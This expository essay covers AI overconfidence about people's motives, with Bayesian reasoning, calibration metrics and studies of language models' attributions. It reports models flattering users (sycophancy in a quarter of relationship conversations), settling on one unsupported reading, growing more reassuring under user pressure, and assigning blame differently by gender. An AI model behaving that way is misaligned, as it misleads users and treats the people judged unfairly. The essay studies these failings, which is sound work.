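# Training language models to consider rival explanations before judging people

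## What it means to be overconfident about a person

Many people now use language models to make sense of other people. They describe what somebody did and ask why, or paste in a message and ask what the sender meant. The evidence usually fits several answers. A model is overconfident when the confidence it states is higher than the share of its judgements about people that prove right. One proposed remedy is to have the model set out competing explanations before settling on one.

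Suppose a manager tells a model that a colleague has missed three video calls in a fortnight and asks what is going on. The manager has observed only that the colleague's name was missing from the list of participants three times. The invitations may have gone out in the wrong time zone, or the colleague may be looking after a sick parent, may have thought the calls were optional, or may have lost interest in the project. The model could go further and attribute to the colleague a motive (wanting to leave the team), a trait (unreliability), an intention (to snub whoever runs the calls) or guilt (knowing the attendance rule and breaking it). The participant list shows none of these, and a colleague who had the wrong time in the calendar may not be unreliable at all.

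Managers consult models about their staff. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) describes a survey of 1,342 American managers by Resume Builder, a careers site. 65% used AI at work, and 94% of that group used it for decisions about their direct reports. The figures don't show what the managers typed, and some may only have used it to tidy their notes for a performance review.

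For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Relationships made up 12% of them. The researchers warn against "excessively confident verdicts" from one-sided accounts, such as agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. An automated grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 25% of the relationship conversations, against 9% overall. These figures don't show how often Claude was wrong about the partners, because nobody checked what the partners had done.

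### Why these conclusions are hard to check

A manager who decides that a colleague has lost interest may never learn whether that was true, because she can't observe the colleague's thoughts, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Imagining oneself in the other person's place is a poor substitute for evidence. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt someone's perspective makes them better at reading that person. They concluded that people have to get the other person's perspective, which in practice means asking. According to *Through a looking glass, darkly*, people trying to understand another mind also seem largely unable to tell whether their method works.

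The account also usually comes from one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short legal disputes and asked them to guess how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Many of the students had read only one side's, and the experimenters reminded them of this with every case. These students still leaned towards the side they had read, guessing an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after the defendant's. They were also more confident than students who had read both sides, despite having less information: the ranges they gave around their guesses averaged 10.4 votes wide, against 11.1. Compared with the guesses of students who had read both sides, theirs were less accurate after the plaintiff's arguments and about as accurate after the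 defendant's.

The students who were given only one side of the argument were slightly more confident than those given both, though missing half the argument should have made them less confident. They were predicting votes, not working out what had really happened. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people are more confident when a story is more coherent, and one side's story is more coherent than two sides' together.

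People are also overconfident when nothing reminds them that information is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. Participants who had read the arguments for only one option felt as well informed as those who had read both, and they were more confident in their advice (71 against 65 on a scale of 100). The task concerned a school, so it bears on judgements of people only by analogy. The paper also gives an example about a person, in which a driver gets annoyed at a car that won't move off from a stop sign, then sees that it is waiting for a mother with a pushchair.

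In the example of the missed calls, the colleague isn't in the conversation, so they can't tell the model that the invitations came through for three in the morning.

People are overconfident even when their predictions can be checked. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people made more than 10,000 judgements predicting their own behaviour and that of others. They were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Overconfidence about motives could be larger or smaller, and it is much harder to measure than overconfidence about behaviour, which can be observed afterwards.

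### Hypotheses, evidence and Bayes' rule

Suppose the manager already half believes that the colleague has lost interest. That is the focal hypothesis, the explanation that the judge thought of first and is testing. A rival hypothesis is another explanation that fits the same evidence but cannot be true together with the focal one. This condition is hard to meet when explaining people's behavior because motives mix. A colleague can have a sick parent and also be bored with the project. One solution is to make every hypothesis a claim about the main reason for the absences, so that only one can be true. The catch-all is the possibility that none of the listed explanations is right. For example, the colleague may have attended by telephone and appeared in the software only as a number.

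The base rate of an explanation is how common it is before considering the evidence in a particular case, such as the share of all missed calls in the firm that are due to calendar mistakes. Evidence is diagnostic when it is clearly more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Three missed calls are weak diagnostic evidence because either a wrong time zone or boredom would produce them. It would be more telling if the colleague had joined every call arranged by the local office and missed only those arranged from abroad.

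In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of research on how people favour what they already believe, Nickerson (1998) points out that someone who considers only one hypothesis can see that an observation fits it but cannot tell whether the observation is diagnostic, because it may fit other hypotheses equally well. This is the basic reason for listing rival explanations.

Bayes' rule puts the pieces together. To find how probable an explanation is once the evidence is in, multiply its base rate by how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Then divide by the sum of that same product for every explanation, the catch-all included. With listed hypotheses $H_1$ to $H_n$, a catch-all $H_c$ and evidence $E$:

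$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{P(E \mid H_1)\,P(H_1) + \dots + P(E \mid H_n)\,P(H_n) + P(E \mid H_c)\,P(H_c)}$$

An explanation's probability is its own weight divided by the total weight of all the explanations, including a catch-all for those not listed. If a rival is left out and its weight isn't added to the catch-all, the total is too small, so every explanation still on the list comes out too probable.

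Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, applies this form of the rule to criminal trials, where judges and jurors can compare only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. Dividing one explanation's product by another's requires no catch-all, but it gives only their relative probability. One explanation could be four times as probable as the other while both are improbable. As Jellema notes, the ratio converts into a probability only if the two explanations exclude each other and no third is possible.

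Nobody can say precisely how likely three missed calls would be under the catch-all, because it covers explanations nobody has thought of. For the courtroom, Jellema proposes asking whether there is good reason to suspect that plausible unlisted scenarios exist. If there is, guilt is not proven. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, split a new theory off from the catch-all when it turns up and keep the remainder as the new catch-all. People without training tend to give unlisted explanations too little weight, as Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) explain in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*.

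### Calibration and discrimination

A single judgement can't show overconfidence. A model that gives 90% to "lost interest" and is wrong may have met the one case in ten where that is expected. Testing for overconfidence takes a set of judgements with known answers, which can be used to measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of judgements at that confidence that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the conclusions it holds at 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well it tells true cases from false ones, whatever its general level of confidence.

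Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. To compute it, we group the $N$ judgements by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group $b$, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgements $n_b$ in the group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ that a judgement is right and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if it was right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better for both.

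$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. The bet is that, when one right and one wrong judgement are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

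Suppose four models each explain the same ten absences. They all choose the same explanations, of which six later prove right and four wrong. The models differ only in the confidence they stated.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten (6 right) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% on all ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 80% on five (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
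| D | 100% on five (4 right), 60% on five (2 right) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Model A's stated confidence was 90%, but it was right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.30. Each right judgement adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its Brier score and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, before averaging, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which of the ten conclusions to act on.

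Model C is also calibrated, and its confidence figures are useful because its 80% conclusions are more likely to be right than its 40% ones. (A leading explanation can have a probability below 50% when it has several rivals.) Pairing each of C's right judgements with each of its wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right judgement has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or 0.71. Model D separates right from wrong judgements exactly as well as C does, but its confidence is 20 points too high in every case. D has the same Brier score as B for a different reason, so the Brier score alone would not distinguish D from B.

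*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same degenerate case as Model B, in which ECE is zero but discrimination is at chance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write that a model which hedges on every response "provides no useful signal", and they count this as a calibration failure. By their own definition, a hedge at the right level is calibrated, so it seems better to say that Model B lacks discrimination. They also checked the published reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

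The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) uses a version that adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the formula above. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 on this version, while forecasting the base rate for those ten occasions every time would have scored 0.42. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the times that forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, which they could discover because anyone can observe whether it rained.

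### Prompts and training

A prompt is the text that a model receives with a request. It changes the information the model works from but not the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A manager can add an instruction to list four other explanations first, but has to add it again in the next conversation. Prompts alone can make a real difference. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that GPT-3, an early large model, improved from 64.3% to 71.2% on a set of trivia questions when the prompt included worked examples. Training changes the weights, so a habit the model learns that way should appear whether or not anyone asks for it.

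Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Here, these would be written answers that list possible explanations before giving a judgement. The model learns to predict such text piece by piece, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One worry is that it could learn to write such lists without weighing the explanations in them.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training strengthens the behaviour behind the high scores. This requires a way to score answers, but nobody has to write an ideal one. Scoring is easy in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition exam when its rewards depended on correct answers and proper format. But there is seldom a known correct explanation for a colleague's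 absences, and rating how fair-minded a reply looks doesn't measure whether its judgement is correct. Lambert calls the reward in training on human preferences at best a proxy for the real aim, and warns that models can over-optimise it.

Suppose model A starts listing rival explanations before it judges a person, either because a prompt demands it or because training has made it a habit. If its confidence falls from 90% to 60% across the board, it becomes model B. That has some value, since a manager might hold off on a warning letter, but the model is no better at separating sound conclusions from unsound ones. If its confidence falls mainly where its conclusions were wrong, it moves towards model C. Listing rivals might also lead it to replace a wrong explanation with the right one, so that more than six of its ten conclusions are correct. Either of these last two changes would mean that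 its conclusions had become better supported. The question is whether listing rivals produces them or only makes the model less confident.

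## How language models explain other people's behaviour

Limited evidence suggests that when a user asks what somebody meant, language models usually settle on one reading rather than volunteering several. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short prompts about situations with more than one plausible reading. In one, a woman laughs at everything the user says all evening, then says goodbye without mentioning another meeting, and the user asks what that tells them. Others concern a supervisor who has turned cold, a teacher who has become distant and a friend who hasn't repaid a debt. The researchers sent each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, with an instruction to be thoughtful and conversational, and collected 72 replies.

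A reply counted as keeping the uncertainty open if it acknowledged that the question was unresolved, didn't settle on one reading and gave no advice that assumed a particular reading. Nine of the 72 replies met all three criteria.

Most of the other replies, 63 in all, favoured a single explanation but hedged it with words such as "maybe" or "it seems". Claude did this most often, in 22 of its 24 replies. It told a student who suspected that a teacher did not think much of them that they were "probably reading too much into it", then offered an alternative as what might really be going on. A reader who looked only for hedging words would score that reply as unsure, even though it left the student with one explanation.

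The prompt's point of view affected which explanation the models settled on. Half of the prompts were in the first person and half described somebody else's situation. The models expanded the user's suspicion into a fuller story in 13 of 36 first-person replies and 7 of 36 third-person replies. They replaced it with a different but equally definite story in 3 first-person replies and 6 third-person ones. In total, they settled on a single account in 16 first-person replies and 13 third-person ones, a small difference. Agreeing with the user is therefore only part of the problem, because models can be just as definite when they disagree.

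There are two reasons to doubt the figure of nine. First, the test for advice is strict. Gemini's recommendation of "a direct, but gentle, conversation" about the unpaid debt counted against it, although Eyal and colleagues' experiments support asking the other person. If we count only replies that gave a single account of what happened or what was meant, the total is 29 of 72. Second, the published counts are inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues describe the nine as free of every pattern they coded, but they found presumptuous advice in all 24 of Gemini's replies and 23 of GPT's, and hedged certainty in 22 of Claude's, so at most three replies could be free of every pattern.

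The first author coded the replies alone, so the paper has no measure of agreement between coders. The replies date from March 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. The replies show models giving one answer where the evidence supports several, but they can't show overconfidence in the strict sense, because nobody knows what the woman at the end of the evening was thinking.

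### When the user asks for a list

In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, MentalLoom, on eight models with downloadable weights. It has 604 invented episodes. In one, a friend called Alex hands the user two concert tickets, asks whether they want to come on Saturday, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. The researchers used a model to screen the episodes and kept those in which the behaviour could naturally reflect either a friendly or an unfriendly attitude to the user.

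Each conversation had four turns, and the user never added any evidence about the episode. The opening request was for a numbered list of as many plausible explanations as the model could think of. The user then asked three times what explained the behaviour, sounding more troubled each time. Another model graded every explanation as merely possible, as likely or preferred, or as highly certain. These are the averages across the eight models:

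| Turn | The user's request | Possible | Likely | Highly certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List as many plausible explanations as you can | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | I keep replaying this; what explains it? | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 | I still feel unsettled; what explains it? | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| 4 | I need a clear answer; what explains it? | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Fong and colleagues conclude that certainty grew under repeated questioning although the evidence stayed the same. The table supports this only in part. Commitment to an explanation is higher in the last turn than in the first, but nearly all of the increase is in explanations graded as likely, and the largest increase comes when the user stops asking for a list. The models then became more tentative again, but later partly reversed that change. On average, high certainty was almost the same in the last turn as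 in the first. It rose from 2.5% to 18.3% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 7.2% to 14.4% in Nemotron-3-Super, and fell in the other six models.

A better test of the conversation's effect was to send the last request on its own. The models were less certain then than when the same request came at the end of the dialogue, even though the dialogue had begun with a list of rival explanations that the models could still read. This weakens the case that listing rivals has a lasting effect. However, two rounds of anxious questions came between the list and the last request, and pressure from a user may change a model's confidence by itself, as simply challenging its answer can.

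In the two studies, models that got an ordinary question mostly settled on one reading, and models that got a request for a list mostly offered possibilities. The request for a list may not explain this difference, because the studies also used different situations and different models, some more than a year apart. Yuan and colleagues judged whole replies by hand, whereas Fong and colleagues had a model grade each explanation separately. Under their grading rules, a flat statement such as "She was distracted" counts as highly certain when it stands alone but as merely possible inside a list of possibilities, so some of the 93.6% results from the format.

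The change between the first two turns of MentalLoom is a fairer comparison, since the models and episodes are the same. But the second request differs in several ways at once: it drops the list, asks for only a few sentences, reveals that the user is upset and comes after an earlier answer. A controlled experiment would give the same models the same episodes, randomly assign which prompts include the instruction to list rival explanations, and then use identical wording to ask every model for a final judgement. It would also need episodes whose true explanation is known, because tentative wording can be as badly calibrated as confident wording.

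In MentalLoom, the share of explanations that implied something kind or reassuring about the other person's attitude to the user rose from 18.2% in the first turn to 37.3% in the fourth, while the share that implied something unkind fell from 9.7% to 6.5%. Llama-3.3-70B changed most abruptly. Its share of unkind explanations fell from 24.0% in the third turn to 5.2% in the fourth, after the user had said only that they needed a clear answer, which is no evidence that the other person likes them.

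### Kinder motives than people see

Models favour kind explanations even when there is no distressed user to reassure. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story that other researchers had already given to two samples of 125 and 742 people. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. Readers rated Bauer's character and, on a scale from 1 to 6, how far Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague.

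The models' judgments of character largely matched people's, with the four choices ranked in much the same order, but their explanations of motives differed in ways that comparing character judgments alone would have missed. On average, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did, the wish to harm 1.07 points lower and self-interest 0.91 points lower. People who read that Bauer had reported the fraud rated his concern for others about the same as people who read that he had kept quiet (a difference of 0.01 points), but rated his hostility 0.66 points higher. Every model rated his concern for others higher when he reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points.

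Two months later, a follow-up by Wu and Shi (2026), *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tested Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, and four Claude models, including Fable 5.1. Compared with people, all five models rated a Bauer who reported as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile. The size of the gap varied a good deal. For hostility, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.97 points in Gemma and from 0.08 to 1.71 in the Claude models.

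The prompts told the models to answer as an invented survey respondent of a given age and gender, so the gap between their ratings and people's ratings measures a departure from human opinion. It doesn't show who is closer to the truth about real whistleblowers, because Bauer is fictional and people may be too ready to suspect a whistleblower.

Ratings have another weakness here, because the questionnaire supplies the hypotheses. A model that would never mention spite unprompted still has to rate it. Wu and Shi therefore used an earlier study in which 201 people had explained, in their own words, the behaviour of Stephan, an insurance employee who either keeps quiet about his colleagues misleading customers or reports them. Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5% to 16.3% of the answers mentioned a hostile motive, such as getting back at the colleagues. When Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the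 sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story, 0 to 1% of the completions mentioned a hostile motive.

They then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, and the share rose to between 55% and 93%. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair left the share between 0% and 7%, so the content of the added sentence mattered. Gemma can evidently produce the hostile explanation, but it rarely does so unless it is given a reason.

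Most people didn't mention hostility either, but in a group of fifty several will, whereas a user who asks Gemma the question a hundred times may never see it mentioned. The jump after the grudge sentence may also be too large. A grudge makes spite more likely, but people with grudges also report fraud because it is fraud. No human participants read the version with the grudge, so we can't say whether 93% is too high.

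### Is the suspicion missing or held back?

Gemma does not mention hostility. It may not form the hypothesis, or it may form it and leave it out, perhaps because training discouraged unkind remarks about people who report wrongdoing. In the second case, an instruction to be frank might be a sufficient remedy.

To find out, Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with readings from inside the model. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and a simple classifier known as a linear probe can learn to recognise a particular property in them. The researchers trained one probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the motive they stated. They applied the probes to the story of Dr Bauer at the point where Gemma was about to print its rating, and put both measurements on the same scale:

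$$I = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}$$

Here $x$ is either the probe's score or the model's rating, $\mu_1$ is its average for training texts that state the motive outright, and $\mu_0$ is its average for texts that state the opposite motive. Harm counts as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. A value of 1 means that the motive registers as strongly as if the text had stated it. If the value for the rating is well below the value for the probe, the rating understates the motive relative to the model's internal representation, and if it is well above, the rating overstates it.

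| Motive | Internal, reported to clinic | Rating, reported to clinic | Internal, reported to authorities | Rating, reported to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For the two unkind motives, the internal readings are about as low as the ratings, which suggests that Gemma forms little suspicion in the first place. For the two kind motives, the ratings are far above the internal readings. Gemma rated Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people whom other texts explicitly described as acting from duty.

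Low readings could also mean that the probe can't detect hostility, so the researchers tested it. When the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When the story only gave him cause for resentment, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The probe therefore seems to work, but it reads only one kind of signal in one small model, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude. The result for hostility is also less clear than the one for self-interest. The rating is slightly below the internal reading in both cases, and although neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, the data don't rule out that the model slightly understates the hostility it infers.

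If this is right, asking the model to be blunt won't help much, because something first has to make it construct the hostile explanation. Wu and Shi similarly argue that adjusting a model's answers could correct the exaggerated virtue but couldn't restore a suspicion that is barely present. They didn't try asking Gemma for a list of rival explanations. The closest evidence comes from MentalLoom, where about one in ten of the explanations in the opening lists was unkind to the user, compared with 6.2% when the user next asked an ordinary question. Even one unkind explanation in a list of ten is enough to show a reader the possibility.

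### Which rival goes missing

A model may judge someone too kindly if it overlooks an unkind explanation for a creditable act. People usually worry about the opposite error, as when a model declares that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Suppose a model is explaining why someone reported a colleague, and spite is the main reason for one in ten such reports. If the model leaves out spite and doesn't add its share to the catch-all for unlisted explanations, then by Bayes' rule every other explanation becomes too probable by a factor of 1/0.9, so a 72% probability of duty becomes 80%. The error is modest on average, but it matters to a colleague whose accuser did act from spite.

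The reverse also occurred in the same experiments. When Stephan kept quiet about his colleagues, all 100 of Gemma's completions gave a self-interested motive, and only 13 mentioned concern for others. Among people, 81% mentioned self-interest and 53% mentioned concern for others. Many of them evidently thought Stephan might be protecting somebody, an idea that rarely appeared in Gemma's answers. Gemma also rated a silent Dr Bauer lower than people did on duty and concern for others.

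The model seems to attribute good motives to people who do the right thing and selfish motives to people who don't, so calling it charitable would be too simple. If this holds more widely, it would treat a colleague who misses three video calls as it treated Stephan when he kept quiet, and generous explanations would be the most likely to be left out. A prompt that asks for rival explanations in general may not recover them, because a model could comply by listing four selfish motives.

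Leaving out a motive can also change who gets the blame. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame each person in a story deserved: none, low, medium or high. On questions where both human experts agreed, the best model, Grok-4.3, matched their answer 58% of the time. The researchers also trained probes on five smaller open models to detect features that psychologists think determine blame. In some models, the probes detected whether a person had acted deliberately with close to 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers strengthened that internal signal, the models tended to assign more responsibility and blame, and when they weakened it, less. In these models, at least, the judgment depends partly on how the model interprets the person's action.

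### Explanations that depend on who the person is

Even a complete list of explanations won't help if a model weighs the same explanation differently for different people. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post in four versions, changing only the genders of the narrator and the other party, and asked four models for a verdict on each version.

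In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree doesn't seem worth the extra rent and debt. All four models found the narrator blameless when he was a man writing about his boyfriend, but three of the four found him at fault when he was writing about his girlfriend. In the girlfriend version, GPT-5 mini described the same refusal as pressure on her career decisions.

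Changing one person's gender altered between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model doesn't always give the same verdict on the same post. Chance would favour men as often as women, but 64% to 73% of the changes favoured women. The other party's gender mattered more than the narrator's. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds that a model would blame the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2.

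Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, studied how models explain success and failure. They wrote short statements in which a named person wins a competition, say, or fails a class, and used the names to suggest gender, race, religion or nationality. Three open models then chose among effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. From the probabilities that a model gave to the four options, the researchers computed how far it credited the person over the circumstances:

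$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

A positive $d$ is flattering after a success and unflattering after a failure. The scores differed between groups, most of all between men and women. Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, White men received mostly external ones, and the models often blamed French, German and Japanese people themselves for their failures. It is safer to conclude that the explanation changes with the name, in directions that vary from model to model. All three models, however, blamed a person's own effort or ability for a failure more when a second person had failed at the same task than when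 the first person appeared alone.

Information about the circumstances can reduce this sort of bias. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) describes prompts that add the goal and context of a social media message before a model classifies it. With these prompts, three open models showed less bias between personal and situational causes and classified the messages more accurately. However, someone who asks a model about a colleague's behaviour often doesn't know these facts about the situation.

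Fixed options make it easy to compare one name with another, but they limit which explanations a model can give. Raj and colleagues give the example of Mary, who didn't receive an award in a mathematics competition because she never took part. Their test offered only effort, ability, difficulty and luck as explanations, and none of these covers her case.

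## Why naming a rival explanation changes the probability

Bayes' rule shows how much leaving out one rival explanation can change the manager's estimate of why a colleague missed three video calls. Suppose that 20% of people in the colleague's position have lost interest in their project, 10% are caring for a sick relative and 10% have the wrong times in their calendar, with no one in more than one group. The other 60% fall under the catch-all, which here includes people with no particular problem. The table adds the chance that someone in each group would miss three calls in a fortnight. All the numbers are invented.

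| Explanation | Base rate | Chance of three missed calls | Product | Probability given the missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost interest | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 49.5% |
| Sick relative | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 24.8% |
| Wrong calendar | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 19.8% |
| Anything else | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 5.9% |

The products add up to 0.202, so the probability that the colleague has lost interest is 0.100/0.202, or about 50%.

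Now suppose the manager thinks only of lost interest. The sick relative and the wrong calendar become part of "anything else", whose base rate rises to 0.8. She asks how often somebody who is still interested would miss three calls, pictures a colleague with nothing unusual happening, and again answers 2%.

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.100}{0.116} \approx 86\%$$

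She could have put the rivals into the catch-all and still have got 50% if she had used the average over everyone in the enlarged group, (0.050 + 0.040 + 0.012)/0.8, or 12.75%. Her mistake was to use 2%, less than a sixth of the right figure. She didn't picture the carers and the people with a wrong calendar, who make up only a quarter of the enlarged group but account for 88% of its cases of three missed calls.

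If she names the sick relative and leaves the calendar in the catch-all at 2%, the probability of lost interest falls from 86% to 61%. Naming the calendar as well lowers it to 50%, and she has learned nothing new about the colleague at either step.

### Support theory

People make this kind of mistake often enough that psychologists have a theory of it. Tversky and Koehler set it out in *Support Theory* (1994), and Rottenstreich and Tversky extended it in 1997. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, the strength of the evidence that the judge sees for it. The judged probability of a focal hypothesis $A$ against an alternative $B$ is its share of the total:

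$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

When $B$ is just "not $A$", it lumps several rivals together. As Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain, a lumped description usually gets less support than one that lists its parts, and the listed version gets less than the parts would if people judged each separately. For rivals $R_1$ and $R_2$:

$$s(\text{not } A) \;\le\; s(R_1 \text{ or } R_2) \;\le\; s(R_1) + s(R_2)$$

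Spelling out the parts of a hypothesis is called unpacking. Unpacking the alternative raises its support and lowers the judged probability of the focal hypothesis, while unpacking the focal hypothesis raises its own judged probability. A model that unpacks a user's suspicion into boredom, resentment and a secret job search may therefore make the suspicion seem more probable without adding any evidence.

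Koehler and colleagues measure the loss with a discount $w$, which is the support for the lumped alternative divided by the total support its parts would get separately. If support is base rate times fit and $w$ is 1, the formula gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. The manager gave the lumped alternative a support of 0.016 when the support for its parts totaled 0.102, so her $w$ was 0.16.

Naming a rival explanation changes the probability partly because a list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, and partly because a possibility seems weightier once somebody mentions it. Koehler and colleagues also suggest that people judge "not $A$" as a single composite of the alternatives. If all the other suspects in a burglary are male but only one is left-handed, the composite is male but loses the left-handedness, so a clue pointing to a left-handed burglar may no longer count against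 the suspect being judged.

They tested the theory on judgements of guilt. Sixty people read about an invented embezzlement case with four suspects, exactly one of them guilty, and each person gave the probability of guilt for two of the suspects. The averages for the four suspects should have added up to 100%, but they came to 167%. When the experimenters added information that strengthened every suspect's motive, the total rose to 194%. In a murder case, it rose from 143% to 181%. These people were overconfident whoever was guilty, because three of the four suspects had to be innocent and even the least suspected averaged 30%. The method is attractive for judgements about people because it can reveal overconfidence even when nobody knows the right answer.

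According to the paper, the discount is larger when the focal hypothesis is strong, because someone who already has a likely answer has less reason to consider the others one by one. The evidence for this is stronger in the experiments on guessing a student's main subject than in those using crime stories, where a constant discount fitted about as well.

In one of the student experiments, some participants judged, for example, how likely it was that Greg majored in economics "rather than another social science", while others saw the three other subjects named. Across the six sets of evidence, the probabilities for the four subjects totalled 138% to 188% with the short wording and 127% to 159% with the names, so naming the rivals removed only part of the excess over 100%. A model that mentions three alternatives but gives a probability only for the explanation it favours could also overestimate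 that explanation's probability. It seems better to prompt the model to give every explanation a probability, with the total equal to 100%.

These experiments tested people, and a language model might not share their limits of memory and attention. But a person or a model that rates the catch-all as if it contained only uneventful cases will get the same 86%.

### What professionals leave out

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways in which something can go wrong, grouped into branches. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a 1978 experiment in which they showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other students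 saw a tree without three of the named branches. They should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" by the total that the first group gave the missing branches. The experimenters repeated the test with car mechanics who had an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Judges | Branches removed | "Other" should have received | "Other" received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
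| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The instructions had warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Evidently, people give a catch-all too little weight even when warned. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half the weight it should have had, and the students who saw the same tree gave it under a third. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

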